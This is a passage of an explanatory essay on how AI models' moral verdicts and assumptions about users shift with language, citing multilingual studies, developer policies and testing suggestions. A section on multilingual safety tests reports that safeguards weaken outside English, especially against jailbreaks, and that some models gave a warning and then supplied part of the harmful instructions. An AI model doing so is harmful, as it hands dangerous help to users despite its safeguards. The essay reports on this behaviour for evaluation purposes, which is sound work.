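| None added | English | 24% | 4% | 1% | 72% |
| None added | Chinese | 1% | 51% | 0% | 48% |
| Helpful assistant | English | 25% | 1% | 1% | 73% |
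| Helpful assistant | Chinese | 1% | 45% | 0% | 53% |
| Single answer required | English | 74.5% | 1% | 16% | 9% |
| Single answer required | Chinese | 2% | 53% | 1% | 43% |

All seven models answered about the United States more often when asked in English, and about China more often when asked in Chinese. The developer's home country mattered less than one might expect. When the system prompt required a single answer to an English question, the Chinese models answered about the United States in 81% of responses, compared with 70% for the American models.

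Requiring a single answer tripled the share of English responses that were about the United States, although the instruction didn't include a country. Without that requirement, the models usually compared several countries or answered in general terms. A moral test that allows only "at fault" or "not at fault" may similarly turn a weak assumption about the user into a firm verdict.

Wang and Suresh don't claim to have isolated the effect of language. The translated wording may differ in other ways, and companies may add hidden instructions for some languages. A second annotator agreed with the first on 125 of 150 responses, so the labels are fairly reliable but not exact. The prompts also give much less context than most real questions, which often contain clues about where the person lives.

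The published study gives its two system prompts in English. If it also used them with the Chinese questions, it covers half of the experiment's mismatched combinations, those with English instructions and Chinese questions. But it has no Chinese system prompt for comparison, so it can't show whether the mismatch mattered.

The models' guess would be wrong for many people. Immigrants, international students and the children of migrants often write in the language they find most comfortable, which may not be the main language of the country whose rules apply to them. A Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance could get an answer about the wrong country's system. People who write in their country's main language can have the same problem when that language is English, because many countries share it. Wang and Suresh cite a report of accountants in Canada correcting AI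 advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians.

Moral advice adds another uncertain step, from a person's country to that person's values. Suppose a model assumes a country from the user's language and is right 70% of the time. If 60% of people there hold a certain view about family loyalty, and 30% of the remaining users hold it too, the chance that this user does is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51.

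The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model can make a fairly good guess about a country and still do little better than chance when guessing about the person. The guess is even less reliable for bilingual users, since someone may write to the assistant in English at work and in Arabic at home without changing her mind about what brothers owe their mothers.

A model can often avoid guessing by asking. If q is the probability that its guess is right, L the harm done by advice based on a wrong guess and c the cost of one more question to the user, asking is worthwhile when

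(1 − q) × L > c.

If the assistant's guess is right 90% of the time, a question is worth asking when bad advice would do more than ten times as much harm as the extra question. Advice that might divide a family could easily do that much harm. But Wang and Suresh note that frequent requests for clarification can burden newcomers who don't yet know the terms, and they suggest that a model that answers without asking should state its assumption at the start. For the family quarrel, the assistant could begin by saying that its answer assumes the guests would see the announcement as a serious insult.

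### Adapting to facts and drifting with language

The two positions are closer than they first appear, because a model can respond to facts about a user without responding to the language in which she states them. An experiment can separate the two. In one version of the story, the customer writes that her family talks openly about money. In the other, she writes that they treat any public mention of a debt as a grave insult. The experimenter presents both versions in English and Arabic. These invented rates of blame show two possible results:

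| | Open about money, English | Open about money, Arabic | Grave insult, English | Grave insult, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that adapts to the facts | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Model that drifts with the language | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

If the experimenter gave the first version only in English and the second only in Arabic, both models would go from 40% to 60% and look equally sensitive to culture. Testing both versions in both languages shows that only the first model responds to what the customer wrote about her family. People on both sides could accept the first model's behaviour, since it gives similar verdicts in similar situations and still takes local customs into account.

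They would still disagree about a story that leaves out the family's customs. Someone who favours adapting might let the model treat the customer's use of Arabic as weak evidence of those customs, while someone who favours one verdict would want the model to ignore it. But even on the first view, language should affect the verdict less once the customer explains how her family sees the matter, and if it doesn't, the model isn't using language as evidence about her.

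The verdict should depend on how the guests understood the announcement, since that bears on the harm it did, but not on the customer's nationality by itself.

### What developers say about language

OpenAI comes closest to addressing the question in its guidance for spoken conversations. If a user asks the model to change language or accent, the model shouldn't make other changes to the content of its answer. In one example, a user learning about Mount Everest asks the model to continue in a Nepalese accent. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model also starts talking about "brave sherpas". In another, a user wearing traditional clothes on video asks for dinner recipes, and the model shouldn't base its suggestions on a guess about the user's culture from the clothes. The same reasoning seems to count against guessing a user's moral outlook from their use of Arabic.

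OpenAI's policy on localization, the adaptation of its products to different countries, is harder to apply to moral verdicts. According to *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), local relevance includes "reflecting cultural norms and values". But in OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, localization may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". A verdict on the sister's behaviour is part of an answer's substance but isn't plainly a fact, so the policy could support either position.

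Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override the default of presenting contested moral questions without taking a stance, so the company in the example could tell its assistant to judge from a particular point of view. OpenAI later revised the Model Spec, on August 18, 2026, but none of the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns language.

Anthropic gives more weight to judgment than to rules. By "good values" it means genuine care combined with practical wisdom, not a fixed set of correct values. The company hopes that people from many ethical traditions would find Claude "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy", in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. This approach favours adapting to a person's situation, but it gives no reason to change a verdict when only the language differs.

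Anthropic accepts that relying on judgment makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. If a model's verdict changes with the language, an outsider may struggle to tell whether the model has adapted to the context or drifted, since no written rule specifies the correct verdict. The company sees a stronger case for firm rules where errors would be severe, which suggests that consistency between languages matters most there.

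### Safety tests in several languages

In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute, government bodies from several countries, including Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, tested how two older downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, responded to harmful requests in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10% to 15% of the English results. The gap also appeared in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

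Some differences concerned manner more than substance. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which Vij and colleagues explain by local ideas of politeness. Both sides of the argument could accept a softer refusal, because the model still refuses. In Cantonese, Malay and several other languages, however, the models sometimes gave a warning but then supplied part of the harmful instructions, which nobody's moral norms call for.

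The results come from one run per language and few annotators. Vij and colleagues found that literal translation was not good enough because prompts need adapting to each language and culture. Adapting them makes comparison harder, since a prompt rewritten for Kenya is no longer quite the same test as the English original.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) covers newer models. Its published scores come from a sample of 2,680 harmful requests, with 670 each in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Another model scores each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, but only because filters blocked every request before it reached the models, so these scores don't measure how the models themselves behave in any language.

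Of the other 12 models, seven scored lower across the four languages than in English alone, three scored higher and two scored the same. The average drop was 0.03. This understates the gap slightly, because English makes up a quarter of the four-language score. The average for the other three languages is

(4 × four-language score − English score) / 3.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so it averaged (4 × 0.53 − 0.65) / 3 = 0.49 in the other languages. The gap between English and the other languages is therefore 0.16, larger than the 0.12 difference between the two published scores. If the responses are treated as independent, chance could produce a difference of up to about 0.03 between a model's published scores, so many of the other changes are too small to mean much. Only four models changed by more than that, and all four became less safe.

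Neither test measures moral verdicts or covers the combination that the Arabic-speaking customer meets. The joint exercise put each jailbreak prompt and its system instructions in a single message instead of separate roles, and AIR-BENCH Live translates whole requests.

### Measures that suit both positions

A developer can test for drift before settling the moral argument. The family-advice company should start with the language combinations its customers will use. If its system prompt is in English and its customers write in Arabic, French and Hindi, it should test each of those languages with the English prompt. An all-Arabic test leaves out that pairing, which matters most. The company also needs English conversations for comparison and several phrasings of every story, since rewording alone changes many verdicts. Some stories should state the family's customs and some should leave them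 out.

The company should also record which language the model reasons in, when the reasoning is visible. Zhang and colleagues found that models given English system prompts and Hindi questions wrote part of their reasoning in English. If verdicts change only when that happens, the customer's culture has little to do with the change, and translating the system prompt or specifying the reasoning language might prevent it.

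Reports should count the verdicts that become harsher in Arabic separately from those that become more lenient, because the two can cancel out in an average. Someone who wants one verdict everywhere would count all of these changes as failures, while someone who favours adapting would want to compare both kinds of change with the judgments of Arabic speakers, including those who live abroad and those who disagree with the majority. Anthropic says it will be open about ways Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intends, for example in its system cards (the reports that accompany its models). These would be a natural place to publish both counts.
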